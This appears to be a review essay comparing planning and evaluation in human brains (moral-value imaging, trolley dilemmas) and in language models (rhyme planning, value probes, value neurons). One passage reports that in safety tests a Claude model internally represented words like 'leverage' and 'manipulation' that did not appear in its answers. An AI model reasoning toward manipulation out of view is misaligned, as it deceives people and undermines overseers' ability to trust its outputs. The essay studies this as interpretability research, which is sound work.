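T is how long the delay felt to the student, and D is her rating of the patient's deservingness, which depended on the criminal record. K_f and K_m measure how strongly she discounts for T and D respectively. K_m ranged from 0.093 to 7.08, so with D at 10, saving ten people was worth 5.2 to the student with the lowest K_m and 0.14 to the student with the highest. The smooth discounting shows that the students weren't following a fixed rule, such as always refusing to kill or always accepting it above a certain number of lives.

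| Direction of the signal | Main regions |
|---|---|
| Activity rose with financial value | Medial prefrontal cortex; superior temporal sulcus on both sides |
| Activity rose with the value of saving the group | Anterior cingulate cortex; anterior insula; inferior parietal lobe |
| Activity fell with the value of saving the group | Right temporoparietal junction; right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex; posterior cingulate cortex |

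The temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, often becomes active when people think about what others believe or intend. When a signal falls as the value of saving the group rises, Ugazio and colleagues interpret it as the value of not harming the patient. That signal was stronger than the financial one in all three regions in the last row. The signals that rose with the value of saving the group were not significantly stronger than the financial ones. A test for regions that carried both kinds of value found none.

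Ugazio and colleagues conclude that lives and money have at least partly distinct neural currencies, but their table of peak activity makes the separation look less clear. They attribute the financial signal to the vmPFC, but it peaked about 5 cm above the standard reference point, and the vmPFC lies near or below that point. A separate analysis of regions from earlier studies of value supports their conclusion better, because it found financial signals and no moral ones. On the right side of the brain, one area where activity rose with financial value was only about 13 mm from the moral peak in the TPJ. Money and lives may therefore affect neighbouring or even overlapping tissue in opposite directions, which a search for regions where activity rises with both would miss.

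K_f and K_m were also uncorrelated (r = −0.05), which Ugazio and colleagues take as a sign of independent mechanisms. This is weak evidence, because a sample of 25 can't rule out a correlation of about 0.35, and impatience need not correlate with respect for the deserving even if one system calculates both values.

A middle position is that specialised regions assess the moral side of a case and the vmPFC combines the result with other values when a decision requires it. *Neural basis of corruption in power-holders* (2021) supports this with a study of people deciding whether to accept bribes. Activity in the anterior insula reflected the moral drawback of going along with a fraudulent briber, and activity in the right TPJ reflected the harm to a third party. The vmPFC carried a value signal that combined the two. On this view, moral and other values share a common currency only where the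 vmPFC combines them.

Researchers still disagree. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, argues that one general system encodes both moral and non-moral values, but that moral decisions also need signals from the TPJ and medial prefrontal cortex, which represent other people's actions, intentions and emotions. Both sides agree that the TPJ contributes, but disagree about whether it calculates value or only supplies information about people.

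### Moral severity and picture size

Lives and money differ in many ways besides their moral importance. To remove some of these differences, Zhu and colleagues had 53 students make moral and perceptual choices about the same 73 pictures, which showed scenes such as robbery, domestic abuse and sport. This is the study mentioned earlier as an example of one algorithm on different hardware. Each student first rated how severe a moral violation each picture showed and how much of a grey frame the picture covered. The researchers had edited the pictures so that severity and size were unrelated.

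In the scanner, the students saw two pictures at a time and had three seconds to press one of two buttons. In some blocks they chose the worse violation, and in others the larger picture. They made 320 choices, half of each kind. Zhu and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing how much the two pictures differed. Severity ratings differed by 28, 20, 12 or 4 percentage points, and sizes by 16, 12, 8 or 4. The researchers define conflict as 100% minus this difference, so a pair that differs by 4 points has a conflict of 96%. Moral conflict affected only the moral choices and perceptual conflict only the perceptual ones, which shows that the students could ignore the dimension they weren't judging.

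To compare the algorithms, Zhu and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person responds when it reaches either of them. In each short interval dt, the total x changes by

dx = δ dt + noise

where δ is the drift rate, the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer. In the version that won the comparison,

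δ = kE

E is the difference between the two pictures, and k is how efficiently the person uses that difference. The distance between the boundaries, α, represents caution. With the noise at its usual setting, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−αδ)).

Suppose k is 5 and α is 2. For two pictures that differ by 28 points, the drift is 5 × 0.28 = 1.4. The person is right 94% of the time and takes about 0.63 seconds to decide. For a difference of 4 points, the drift is 0.2, accuracy drops to 60%, and the decision takes about 0.99 seconds. Another parameter, the non-decision time, covers the time it takes to see the pictures and press the button.

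Zhu and colleagues tested four versions of the model. In some, E affected the drift, and in some, the boundaries moved closer together over time, so that people needed less evidence to decide. In the best version for both tasks, the drift depended on E and the boundaries stayed fixed. They fitted each person's moral and perceptual choices separately, and the parameters still correlated across tasks, with coefficients of 0.45 for k, 0.54 for caution and 0.68 for non-decision time.

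This is reasonable evidence for a common way of choosing between two answers, but the model is very general. Its accuracy formula is the same S-shaped curve that Crockett and colleagues used for shocks and money. The strongest of the three correlations concerns seeing and pressing, the part of the task that has least to do with morality. The model also takes the severity ratings as given, so it describes how people compare two amounts of wrongness but not how they decide that a robbery is wrong.

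The brain signals differed much more than the behaviour. Activity rose with moral conflict in the right posterior TPJ and the dorsolateral and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. With perceptual conflict, it rose in the occipital cortex, which processes vision, and fell in the left TPJ and the right anterior TPJ. No region responded significantly to both kinds of conflict. When Zhu and colleagues compared the tasks directly, the difference held for the TPJ and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but not for the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.

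Activity in the right TPJ rose with moral conflict in a posterior patch and fell with perceptual conflict in an anterior one. The peaks were about 23 mm apart, so the same tissue did not simply reverse its response. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the posterior patch is more active when people have to imagine the minds of those in the pictures, and that the anterior patch responds when one picture is conspicuously larger. They infer these mental processes from which regions were active, so both suggestions need independent support.

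### What the comparison can establish

Both tasks used the same pictures and buttons, which rules out differences in what the students saw or did with their hands. But the tasks differed in more than moral judgement. To compare violations, the students had to understand what the people in the pictures were doing to each other, whereas they could judge size without noticing any people. Judging which scene is sadder, for example, would require social understanding without a moral verdict. Zhu and colleagues avoided judgements about gender or race because these might prompt moral thoughts, but this made the control task less similar to the moral one.

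The study also provides little evidence about reward. The common currency hypothesis is mainly about values, and the area of a picture has no value to anyone. A brain could put lives, food and money on one scale and still use different tissue for area. The more relevant result is that neither the vmPFC nor the striatum responded significantly to moral conflict or to the severity of the picture the student chose. But no task in the experiment involved reward, so the researchers could not confirm that their method would detect a value signal in these students. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these regions may take part mainly when people trade moral considerations against money.

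Brain activity in the two tasks partly overlapped. In both, slower responses went with more activity in largely the same regions, including the middle cingulate cortex, the insula and the lateral prefrontal cortex. Zhu and colleagues statistically removed this shared activity before looking for conflict signals, and they accept that it may reflect the common algorithm. They did not use pattern analysis, so they may have missed finer similarities.

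Neither task required planning, so the results can't rule out a link between moral judgement and planning, even if moral judgement and size judgement have nothing in common in the brain. Testing for that link would require a third task that used the same pictures but had people choose between actions by working out the consequences of each.

*Parcellation-Based Connectivity Model of the Judgement Core* (Hormovas, Dadario and colleagues, 2023) pooled ten imaging datasets on moral judgement and eleven on risky choices. Moral judgement mostly involved the default mode network, which is also active when people imagine future events. Risky choices involved the central executive network, which people use to hold and manipulate information. Moral judgement may therefore have more in common with imagining events than with calculating odds. However, these overlaps are between large networks, each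 of which does many other things.

### Trolleys, footbridges and cached values

People might judge an act morally by predicting its outcomes, which uses at least the predictive part of planning, or by a stored feeling about that kind of act, which doesn't require prediction. Cushman (2013) and Crockett, in *Models of morality*, propose that people do both, using model-based valuation for the first and model-free valuation for the second. Crockett adds a third, Pavlovian process, which consists of reflexes such as freezing or withdrawing when something bad is about to happen.

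Three versions of the trolley dilemma illustrate the proposal. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes, and the intervention saves them but kills one man. In the side-track case, a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it hits the man. In the trapdoor case, a switch drops him from a footbridge into the trolley's path, and his body stops it. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push him off by hand. People approve of the side-track switch more readily than the trapdoor, and of the trapdoor more readily than the push.

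Crockett uses cached values to explain why people object more to pushing someone than to dropping them through a trapdoor with a switch. Children learn that pushing and hitting people lead to punishment and distress, so pushing a person acquires a low value. Flipping a switch has no such history. The Pavlovian reflex may add to the difference, since physical contact brings screams and frightened faces to mind.

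She explains the other gap by proposing that people prune branches that contain a loss. On the side track, the man's death and the five workers' survival are on separate branches, so a person can stop thinking about his death and still count the five lives. In the trapdoor case, his death is the means of saving them, so the five lives come after it on the same branch, and pruning reduces the weight of both.

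This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts combine. Each life counts as 1, pruning halves the weight of everything on an affected branch, pushing a person has a cached value of −5, and doing nothing has a value of 0. The last column uses the S-shaped choice formula with β at 0.5.

| Case | Outcomes after pruning | Cached value of the act | Total | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
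| Side track | 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Trapdoor | 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 | 0 | 2 | 73% |
| Footbridge | 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 | −5 | −3 | 18% |

Without pruning or cached values, all three totals would be 4. The parts can be added together only if they share a common scale, at least at the moment of decision, so this account of morality also depends on some version of the common currency hypothesis.

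One objection is that almost nobody has pushed a man off a bridge, so people have no past results from which to learn the act's value. Crockett replies that people can acquire cached values by watching others or from what parents tell them. A person can also imagine an act, predict the result and store the value, as the Dyna-Q program does with simulated steps. Cushman describes evidence that people learn from imagined results. When people find out what an option they rejected would have paid, signals in the striatum track this imagined reward, and the strength of the signals predicts later choices.

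The reply makes the account plausible but harder to test. If the model-based process can train the cached values, almost any moral aversion could have come from either source. Crockett also cites findings that stress and raised serotonin make people less willing to accept harm for a greater good. Her account fits these findings, but they predate it.

A better test would adapt the experiments in which rats keep pressing a lever for food after they have eaten their fill. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish bad feelings about what an act causes from bad feelings about the act itself. An actor who has to stab a colleague with a rubber knife knows the knife will do no harm. If he still feels reluctant, and the reluctance fades only with repetition, a cached value would explain this well.

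Critics of two-system theories also object that the two processes depend on each other too much to count as separate. Cushman answers with an analogy to political parties, which cooperate and contain factions but are still worth distinguishing. He thinks cached values even help with planning. Someone who wants to make a sandwich does not consider every possible subgoal, because getting the cheese has a cached value in that situation. If he is right, the same kind of learning that makes pushing a person feel wrong also guides the search for plans. Moral judgement and planning would then share a learning algorithm, though it could run in separate brain tissue for each.

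### Judging someone else's act

In the dilemmas, people say what they would do or permit, but many moral judgements concern acts that someone else has already carried out. According to Cushman (2015), saying that a person did something intentionally means that she formed a plan, carried it out, and brought about the result by doing so. On this analysis, an observer who blames her for intentional harm has to attribute a plan to her.

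One way to do so is inverse planning, in which the observer starts from what she did and asks which goals would have made it a sensible choice. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

P(goals | action) ∝ P(action | goals) × P(goals)

The model of shocks and money can also describe how an observer infers someone's character from a choice. Suppose an observer thinks a stranger is equally likely to be callous (κ = 0.3) or caring (κ = 0.7), and sees her accept 10 units of money for giving someone 10 shocks. With β at 0.5, a callous person would accept 88% of the time and a caring one 12% of the time, so the observer becomes 88% sure that she is callous. If she had earned 30 units for the same shocks, a caring person would accept 73% of the time and a callous one almost always, so the observer would be only 58% sure. A larger profit therefore makes the choice less informative about her character and should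 reduce the blame.

When Crockett and colleagues asked participants to judge other people's choices in the shock task, blame rose with the number of extra shocks and fell as the extra profit grew. Participants' own aversion to harm, measured from their earlier decisions, also affected how much weight they gave to pain and profit. Yu and colleagues conclude that people judge others using computations very similar to those behind their own choices.

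These results don't prove that the participants reconstructed anyone's plan, because a judge who simply added up the pain and subtracted the profit would also blame less when the profit was larger. The two accounts make different predictions when acts have the same results but different purposes. If the stranger believed that the button turned on a lamp, the sum of pain and profit would be the same, but her choice would reveal nothing about how much she minds hurting people. Healthy people usually treat accidents more leniently than deliberate harm, which is evidence that they make some inference about plans. Patients with vmPFC damage tend to neglect such differences.

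The last part of Cushman's analysis, that the actions caused the result, may require another kind of simulation. To decide whether a driver caused a death, an observer can imagine the same scene without the driver's mistake and ask whether the victim would have lived. Researchers call this counterfactual simulation. Like a planner, the observer compares two branches of a tree, but one branch has already happened and the observer has no choice to make.

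Inverse planning and counterfactual simulation both need a causal model, and inverse planning also needs a model of how people choose. An observer could reuse her own planning models, in which case planning and moral judgement would share a representation. But some moral judgements seem not to require reconstructing a person's plan. An observer with a cached aversion to hitting people could condemn an assault at first sight, and a careless driver may deserve blame although he planned no harm. The brain may also process other people's dilemmas differently from one's own. Hormovas and colleagues cite a study in which third-person moral dilemmas engaged the central executive network more, and the default mode network less, than expected. If people judge others with the machinery they use for planning, disrupting it should change their judgements of deliberate harm more than those of equally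 serious accidents.

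## Planning and evaluation inside trained networks

Researchers can't switch off planning in a person and then ask for a moral judgement, but they can try something close to this in an artificial network. So far they have mostly studied planning and evaluation separately. Their experiments suggest that language models often hold information about later steps, or about which option is better, without using it.

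A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, and revises it in a series of layers. The model uses the latest token's final hidden state to compute the probability of every possible next token. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

### Written plans and hidden plans

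A model can plan in writing. Before it answers a question about a maze, it may list some moves, find a dead end and try another route. This reasoning text becomes part of the model's input, so the model can refer back to it. Researchers can also read the text and change a step to see whether the answer depends on it. Latent planning, by contrast, happens entirely in the hidden states and leaves no written record.

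In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a model's hidden states before and after it wrote out its reasoning. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids one step at a time, and trained a small network, or decoder, to predict the model's next ten moves from its hidden states. Before the model wrote any reasoning, their best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, its accuracy was 66.5%.

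For sequences of five or more moves, the hidden states from before the reasoning were more informative. The decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to encode a rough route before it writes anything, and to determine the next move as it writes. Given the decoder's low accuracy, that route must be very rough or very hard to decode.

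These hidden states may also have little influence on the model's choices. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the states the decoder used, one layer at a time, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the team replaced states in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move.

### Looking for a planned rhyme

Rhyming couplets provide a simpler test of latent planning. Suppose a model has to complete a couplet that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright". It could write most of the second line without a plan, then find a rhyme for "fright" at the end. Or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it, in which case information about the rhyme should already be present at the line break.

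In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for rhyme planning in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word appeared. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common tokens. In couplets they did far better, and a probe at the line break outperformed one at the first token of the new line. The line-break probe's advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model to 38 in the largest. In the other two families, it was clear only in larger models.

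A rhyme that can be read from the model's hidden state at the line break isn't necessarily a plan, because that state may only carry information from the word before it. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a line ending in "fear", saved its hidden states, and inserted one of them at the same position while the model was completing the line about "fright". If the second line rhymed with "fear", the copied state had influenced the choice of rhyme. One successful patch produced the ending "someone would appear".

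When Ma and Rui copied the states of all layers at the line break, the rhyme changed in 67% of completions by Gemma-3-27B, the largest Gemma model, but in at most 7% of completions by each of the other 13 models. Copying the states of the first line's last word changed the rhyme in about 75% to 85% of completions by the largest model in each family. So all but one of the models seem to have relied on that word throughout, even where a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break.

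In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30 of 62, just as patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift in influence to five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Patching one or three of these heads had no measurable effect. Patching all five along the path from the last word to the line break changed 57% of the rhymes, close to the 63% they got by replacing the whole hidden state in the best layer.

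The experiment gives good evidence that Gemma-3-27B prepares the rhyme before it writes the line, although the patching used only five pairs of prompts. Patching changed only the target rhyme sound, so it doesn't show that the model had selected a word or compared several ways to reach it. If planning means comparing possible courses of action, a stored rhyme is only one part of it.

The other 13 models may also plan in ways this test can't detect. Copying the state of "fear" into the place of "fright" changes the word the model has to rhyme with, so the second line should change both if the model had planned a rhyme at that word and if it was only remembering the word. Ma and Rui mention earlier evidence of planning at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Gemma-3-27B may not be unique.

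### How far ahead, and how many options

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) asked how far ahead models look and whether they keep track of alternatives. They trained their own small models so they could control the tasks. One task was to continue sentences from an artificial grammar. Another was to find a path between two numbered nodes in a network, given a shuffled list of the connections.

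Instead of training a probe for each fact of interest, they compressed groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes and counted which codes occurred together. From these counts they calculated mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. Suppose A and B each have two equally common codes. If their codes always match, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match three times in four, it is about 0.19 bits, and if they match half the time, it is zero.

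How far a model looks ahead depends on what the task requires. For the grammar, the hidden states before the model began writing were informative mainly about the next few tokens, and their mutual information with the output fell to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens ahead. For the paths, it stayed high for later steps. On short paths with two nodes between start and finish, the early states were more informative about the second node than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models worked backwards from the goal.

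The test for alternatives used networks of nodes, each with two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When the model found one correct path, its early hidden states held more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. The ratio was 7.60 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones with ordinary training to predict the next token, and 6.29 and 1.82 with training to predict several tokens at once.

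We would expect a ratio above one if the models kept both solutions available before choosing, but it could also arise if the early states marked every node that leads to the goal, without assembling the nodes into two paths and comparing them. The ratio also doesn't measure absolute amounts, so 7.60 could come from a little information about the unused path and almost none about the decoy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change the hidden states, so they can't tell whether the unused path affected the answer.

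Networks that play games offer more direct evidence of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues (2024, cited in Ma and Rui) traced learned look-ahead inside a chess-playing network. Bush and colleagues (2025, cited in Arghal and colleagues) did similar work on a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, which shows that a network can acquire look-ahead without imitating people.

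### When a model picks the worse option

A model may predict the consequences of its options but fail to rank them, or rank them but choose badly. Luo and colleagues tried to separate these failures in the models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The number before "B" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

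One task was to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid within 24 moves. Each model could observe only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt listed everything it had found so far. The models reached the goal in 12.6%, 58.1% and 54.6% of the grids respectively. They often went back and forth between the same cells, even after finding an obstacle that should have led them to change route.

The other task was WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model received a shopping instruction, searched for products, clicked on them and bought one. Its reward, from 0 to 1, depended on how well the purchase matched the instruction.

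Luo and colleagues assigned a value to each action to judge the models' choices. In the grid, they used the shortest remaining distance to the goal, treating unexplored cells as free. In WebShop, they had the model continue 40 times from each possible click and averaged the final rewards. Both are forms of the action value Q(s, a). The WebShop value is specific to the model being tested because it depends on what that model does after the click.

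Luo and colleagues then trained linear probes to rank the actions from the model's hidden states, recorded before it produced any answer. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The table shows how often the probe and the model's choice were right. Three of the percentages are calculated from the others in the same row, which add up to 100%.

| Task and model | Both right | Probe right, choice wrong | Probe wrong, choice right | Both wrong |
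|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call this pattern value-policy dissociation. In the grid, the probe was right and the model's choice wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, while the choice was right and the probe wrong in only 0.1% to 1.8%. The gap is this large because the probe was right in about 98% of states or more, which left very few where the model could have done better. In WebShop, the models chose the better product only about half the time, about as often as random guessing between two would.

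The result for GPT-OSS-20B has another possible explanation. This model wrote brief reasoning before each choice, and the probe used its hidden state from before that reasoning, so the reasoning could have led it away from the better action. This explanation is less likely for the two Qwen models because they had no separate reasoning mode.

If the readable value doesn't determine the choice, an association from training might. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some of their grids, and GPT-OSS-20B still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the model's moves off the best route, 75% were towards the key. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles a cached value in people, such as the liking for steak that brings it to mind even when the guest is a vegetarian. But the comparison rests on behaviour alone, and doesn't show that the model stores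 an average of past rewards.

### Why changing the probe's reading was not enough

If a model's choice depended on the value that the probe measures, raising that value for one action should make the model prefer that action. Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the combination of hidden-state numbers that the probe uses. The effect on the models' preferences was small. Larger changes of the same kind worked in some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

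For example, the earlier network had the output 3h₁ + 0h₂. The probe read h₂, which had zero weight in the output, so changing h₂ alone could not affect the choice. Now suppose an extra unit of value normally adds 2 to h₁ and 1 to h₂.

Luo and colleagues therefore developed an alternative, Natural Value Transport. Instead of asking which direction best reveals the value, it learns how the whole hidden state normally changes when value changes:

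Δh ≈ BΔv

Δv is a difference in value, Δh is the accompanying difference in the hidden state, and B is a table of numbers fitted to many examples. In the two-unit network, the method would learn to add 2 to h₁ and 1 to h₂ for each unit of value. This would raise the probe's reading by 1 and the preference by 6.

This method shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. The pattern did not appear with random changes of the same size or with scrambled versions of the method, which broke the learned link between values and hidden states. The direction of the change therefore mattered as well as its size.

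Luo and colleagues then combined the two tools. At each step, the probe identified the better action and the learned change pushed the model towards it. On 100 new grids, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30%. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 58% to 64% and Qwen2.5-32B from 59% to 68%, but these gains of six and nine grids could easily be due to chance. Average rewards in WebShop also rose for all three models, most clearly for Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.358 to 0.452.

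Part of the improvement on the grids may have come from Luo and colleagues replacing impossible moves with the best-scored possible one, if they did this only in the steered runs. Qwen2.5-7B still failed on 70% of grids, although the probe nearly always identified the better move. Natural Value Transport therefore closed only part of the gap between what a probe can read and what the model does.

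It is also unclear whether the learned change acts through value. For the grid, Luo and colleagues fitted it to pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. The hidden states in each pair would differ in the value of the moves, the position of the obstacle, and perhaps the model's preferred move, so the learned change may contain all three. If it directly inserts "go left", it can improve the choice without using value.

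### Whether the model or the probe computes the value

Perhaps the models never formed these values, and the probe calculated them instead. A hidden state might contain the positions of the goal and the obstacles, and the probe could work out the distances from them, like the probe that calculated a profit in the earlier example.

Luo and colleagues reply that their probes were linear, which limits what the probes could calculate. Finding the shortest route around obstacles generally takes more than adding up weighted facts about the map. They also compared the probe with Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus columns to the goal, which ignores obstacles. The probe did much better where an obstacle forced a detour, so it was picking up more than Manhattan distance.

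They also trained a probe to estimate the distance to the goal from each of the 25 cells, except those with known obstacles. It again did much better than Manhattan distance where a detour was necessary. A planner that works backwards from the goal would need these values, but being able to decode them doesn't show that the model produced them that way.

These controls make a simple misreading unlikely, but they don't rule out the possibility that the probe computes the ranking itself. On a 5 × 5 grid with few obstacles, it might approximate the right ranking by weighting facts about which cells are blocked. Those facts were available, since other probes could reconstruct every cell of the known map in 72% to 80% of cases. Stronger controls would train the same probe on an untrained network or directly on the map in the prompt. If it did nearly as well there, that would show that the ranking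 came from the probe. Luo and colleagues compared their probes with rules of thumb but reported neither of these controls.

The objection is stronger for WebShop. Luo and colleagues compared the probe with a score for how many distinctive words the product and the instruction shared, and this score alone predicted reward well. The probe might therefore have detected how well a product matched the request, such as whether a shirt was the requested colour, rather than an estimate of reward.

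### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value in individual neurons, which are single numbers in the hidden state. They defined the value of a partly written solution as the probability that the model would go on to reach a correct answer. They trained a probe to estimate this value, then discarded the neurons that mattered least. The probe kept most of its accuracy with fewer than 1% of the neurons. They call the remaining neurons value neurons.

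The probe could make its estimate before the model wrote anything, but not very accurately. Given one problem that a model would solve and one that it would not, the value neurons ranked the two correctly 67% of the time on average, across four models and two sets of questions. Ranking by question length alone was correct 62% of the time. The early estimate may therefore reflect how hard the problem looks more than any evaluation of a planned solution. The estimate was more accurate by the end of the answer.

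Xu and colleagues then set the most important 1% of value neurons to zero, in one layer at a time, in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers. Removing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. In one of the four layers, the removal cut mathematics accuracy to 37.0%, but factual recall changed much less, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

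Solving mathematics problems may involve planning, so this is the closest these studies come to disrupting evaluation and measuring planning. But the test recorded only whether the final answer was right. A model could fail because it misjudged its partial solutions, lost track of the numbers or could no longer carry out long calculations of any kind. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and warn that the chosen neurons may include some with unusually large activity, and that removing those could disrupt many functions.

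Xu and colleagues found another small group of neurons that tracked changes in value, and called them dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. If one paragraph of a solution raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%, the change is +0.4. An error in reasoning would produce a negative change. They used these neurons to guide a search in which the model wrote four candidate continuations and a separate program kept the one with the highest reading. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program picked at random.

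In this arrangement, the search runs outside the network and uses scores taken from inside it. The experiment therefore shows that internal evaluations can guide a planner, but not that the network itself uses them to plan. The program passes scores between separate parts, though the network may not be divided this way.

### Emotion concepts and a common format

The values in these experiments concern success at a task, whereas human evaluation also includes emotional reactions and moral judgements. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a representation would count as evaluative machinery only if it influenced how the model ranks outcomes or acts, because a representation of fear, for example, could simply help the model write about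 a frightened character.

Later work on the same model suggests how such content might reach other computations. According to global workspace theory, information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when it enters a common space that many specialised processes can read from. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence for something with a similar function in Claude models. The paper does not claim that the models have experiences.

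The researchers measured how a small change in a hidden state would affect the words the model might produce at that point or later, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. This gave them a direction in the hidden state for each word in the model's vocabulary. The J-space is their name for the part of the hidden state that a few of these directions can describe. When they asked the model to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the model named it. Replacing the soccer direction with the one for rugby made the model answer "rugby".

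The J-space accounts for a small part of the model's activity but strongly influences what the model reports. On average, 6% to 7% of the variation in a concept's representation was inside the J-space. When that part was replaced with the matching part of another concept's representation, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was replaced. According to Anthropic, Claude could still converse normally when the J-space was blocked, but it lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

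The J-space contained both strategic and evaluative content. In safety tests, it included strategic words such as "leverage" and "manipulation", and emotional words such as "panic", even when the model's answer mentioned neither strategy nor emotion. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing these representations undid most of the improvement, so evaluative content in the J-space can affect what a model does.

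This is evidence for a shared representation, meaning that plans and evaluations may use one format, but it is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism. A calendar program and a banking program can write to the same screen even though different code produces the appointments and the balances. The method also searches specifically for content that a model could put into words, so any plan or evaluation it finds will be in that format, and others may exist outside it. These directions interact with more of the network than others do, which is better evidence that many parts of the model use them.

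### The missing joint experiment

None of these experiments disrupts planning or evaluation in a model and then measures both. Ma and Rui changed a planned rhyme but did not test evaluation. Luo and colleagues changed representations linked to value and measured the model's choices, but did not check whether it could still predict where each move led. Xu and colleagues damaged value neurons and measured reasoning and factual recall, so it is unclear what went wrong with the reasoning.

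Researchers could adapt the matched-task test to language models by using stories about doors. In a planning trial, the model reads that each of two doors leads to a corridor and each corridor to an outcome, such as a free meal or a sprained ankle, and then chooses a door. In an evaluation trial, it chooses between the same two outcomes directly. In a prediction trial, it says which outcome lies behind each door. In a fourth type of trial, it reads about two completed acts and picks the worse one. The model answers each question in one word, without written reasoning, so that any planning happens inside the network.

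To find which parts of the network to disrupt, the researchers would patch between pairs of stories. Pairs that differ only in which door leads where should reveal the states the model uses for prediction, and pairs that differ only in how good an outcome is should reveal those it uses for evaluation. The researchers would then disrupt each set of states and test the model on all four kinds of trial and on factual recall, with random disruptions as a control.

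The researchers would again supply the scores to tell the possible arrangements apart, this time by stating in the prompt how good each outcome is. If one disruption impairs both prediction and evaluation but leaves factual recall intact, one mechanism may do both. If recall is impaired too, the disruption was probably too broad.

The trials about completed acts would test whether moral judgement uses the same evaluator as choices between outcomes. If both fail, that would support a shared mechanism, provided that the network can still make equally difficult comparisons that involve no evaluation, such as which of two objects is longer. If only the choices fail, the network probably has another way to make moral judgements.

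The prediction trials would also make the transfer test more informative. In that test, researchers copy the activity for a high score into a poor branch of a plan. Suppose they copy the activity for the free meal to the door that leads to the sprained ankle, and the model now prefers that door. If the model also predicts a free meal behind it, the copied activity represented the outcome itself as well as its value.

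Such an experiment would need to cover several models, because a result from one may not hold for others. In the rhyme study, only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, showed evidence of preparing its rhymes at the line break.

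## Whether imitating human reasoning reproduces human machinery

Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote, and much of that text records people making plans and passing judgement. One might therefore expect the models to have picked up the human arrangement of planning and evaluation, even though nobody built it into them. The argument has four premises:

1. In people, planning and evaluation share machinery, in some stated sense.
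2. Records of human reasoning carry marks of this arrangement.
3. Training a network to reproduce the records favours a network organised in the same way over others that would produce the same output.
4. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, leaves that organisation in place.

If all four are true, the finished model has the human arrangement.

Evidence from brain damage favours the view that human planning and value judgement rely on partly separate mechanisms that exchange results, rather than on a single mechanism. A network has no brain tissue, but it could use the same algorithm or representation, or be divided into the same parts.

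The argument doesn't depend on that reading of the evidence. If human planning and evaluation turned out to be completely separate, the other three premises would predict separate mechanisms in the network too. Doubts about the first premise therefore affect what a network would inherit, but not whether it inherits anything, which depends on the other three.

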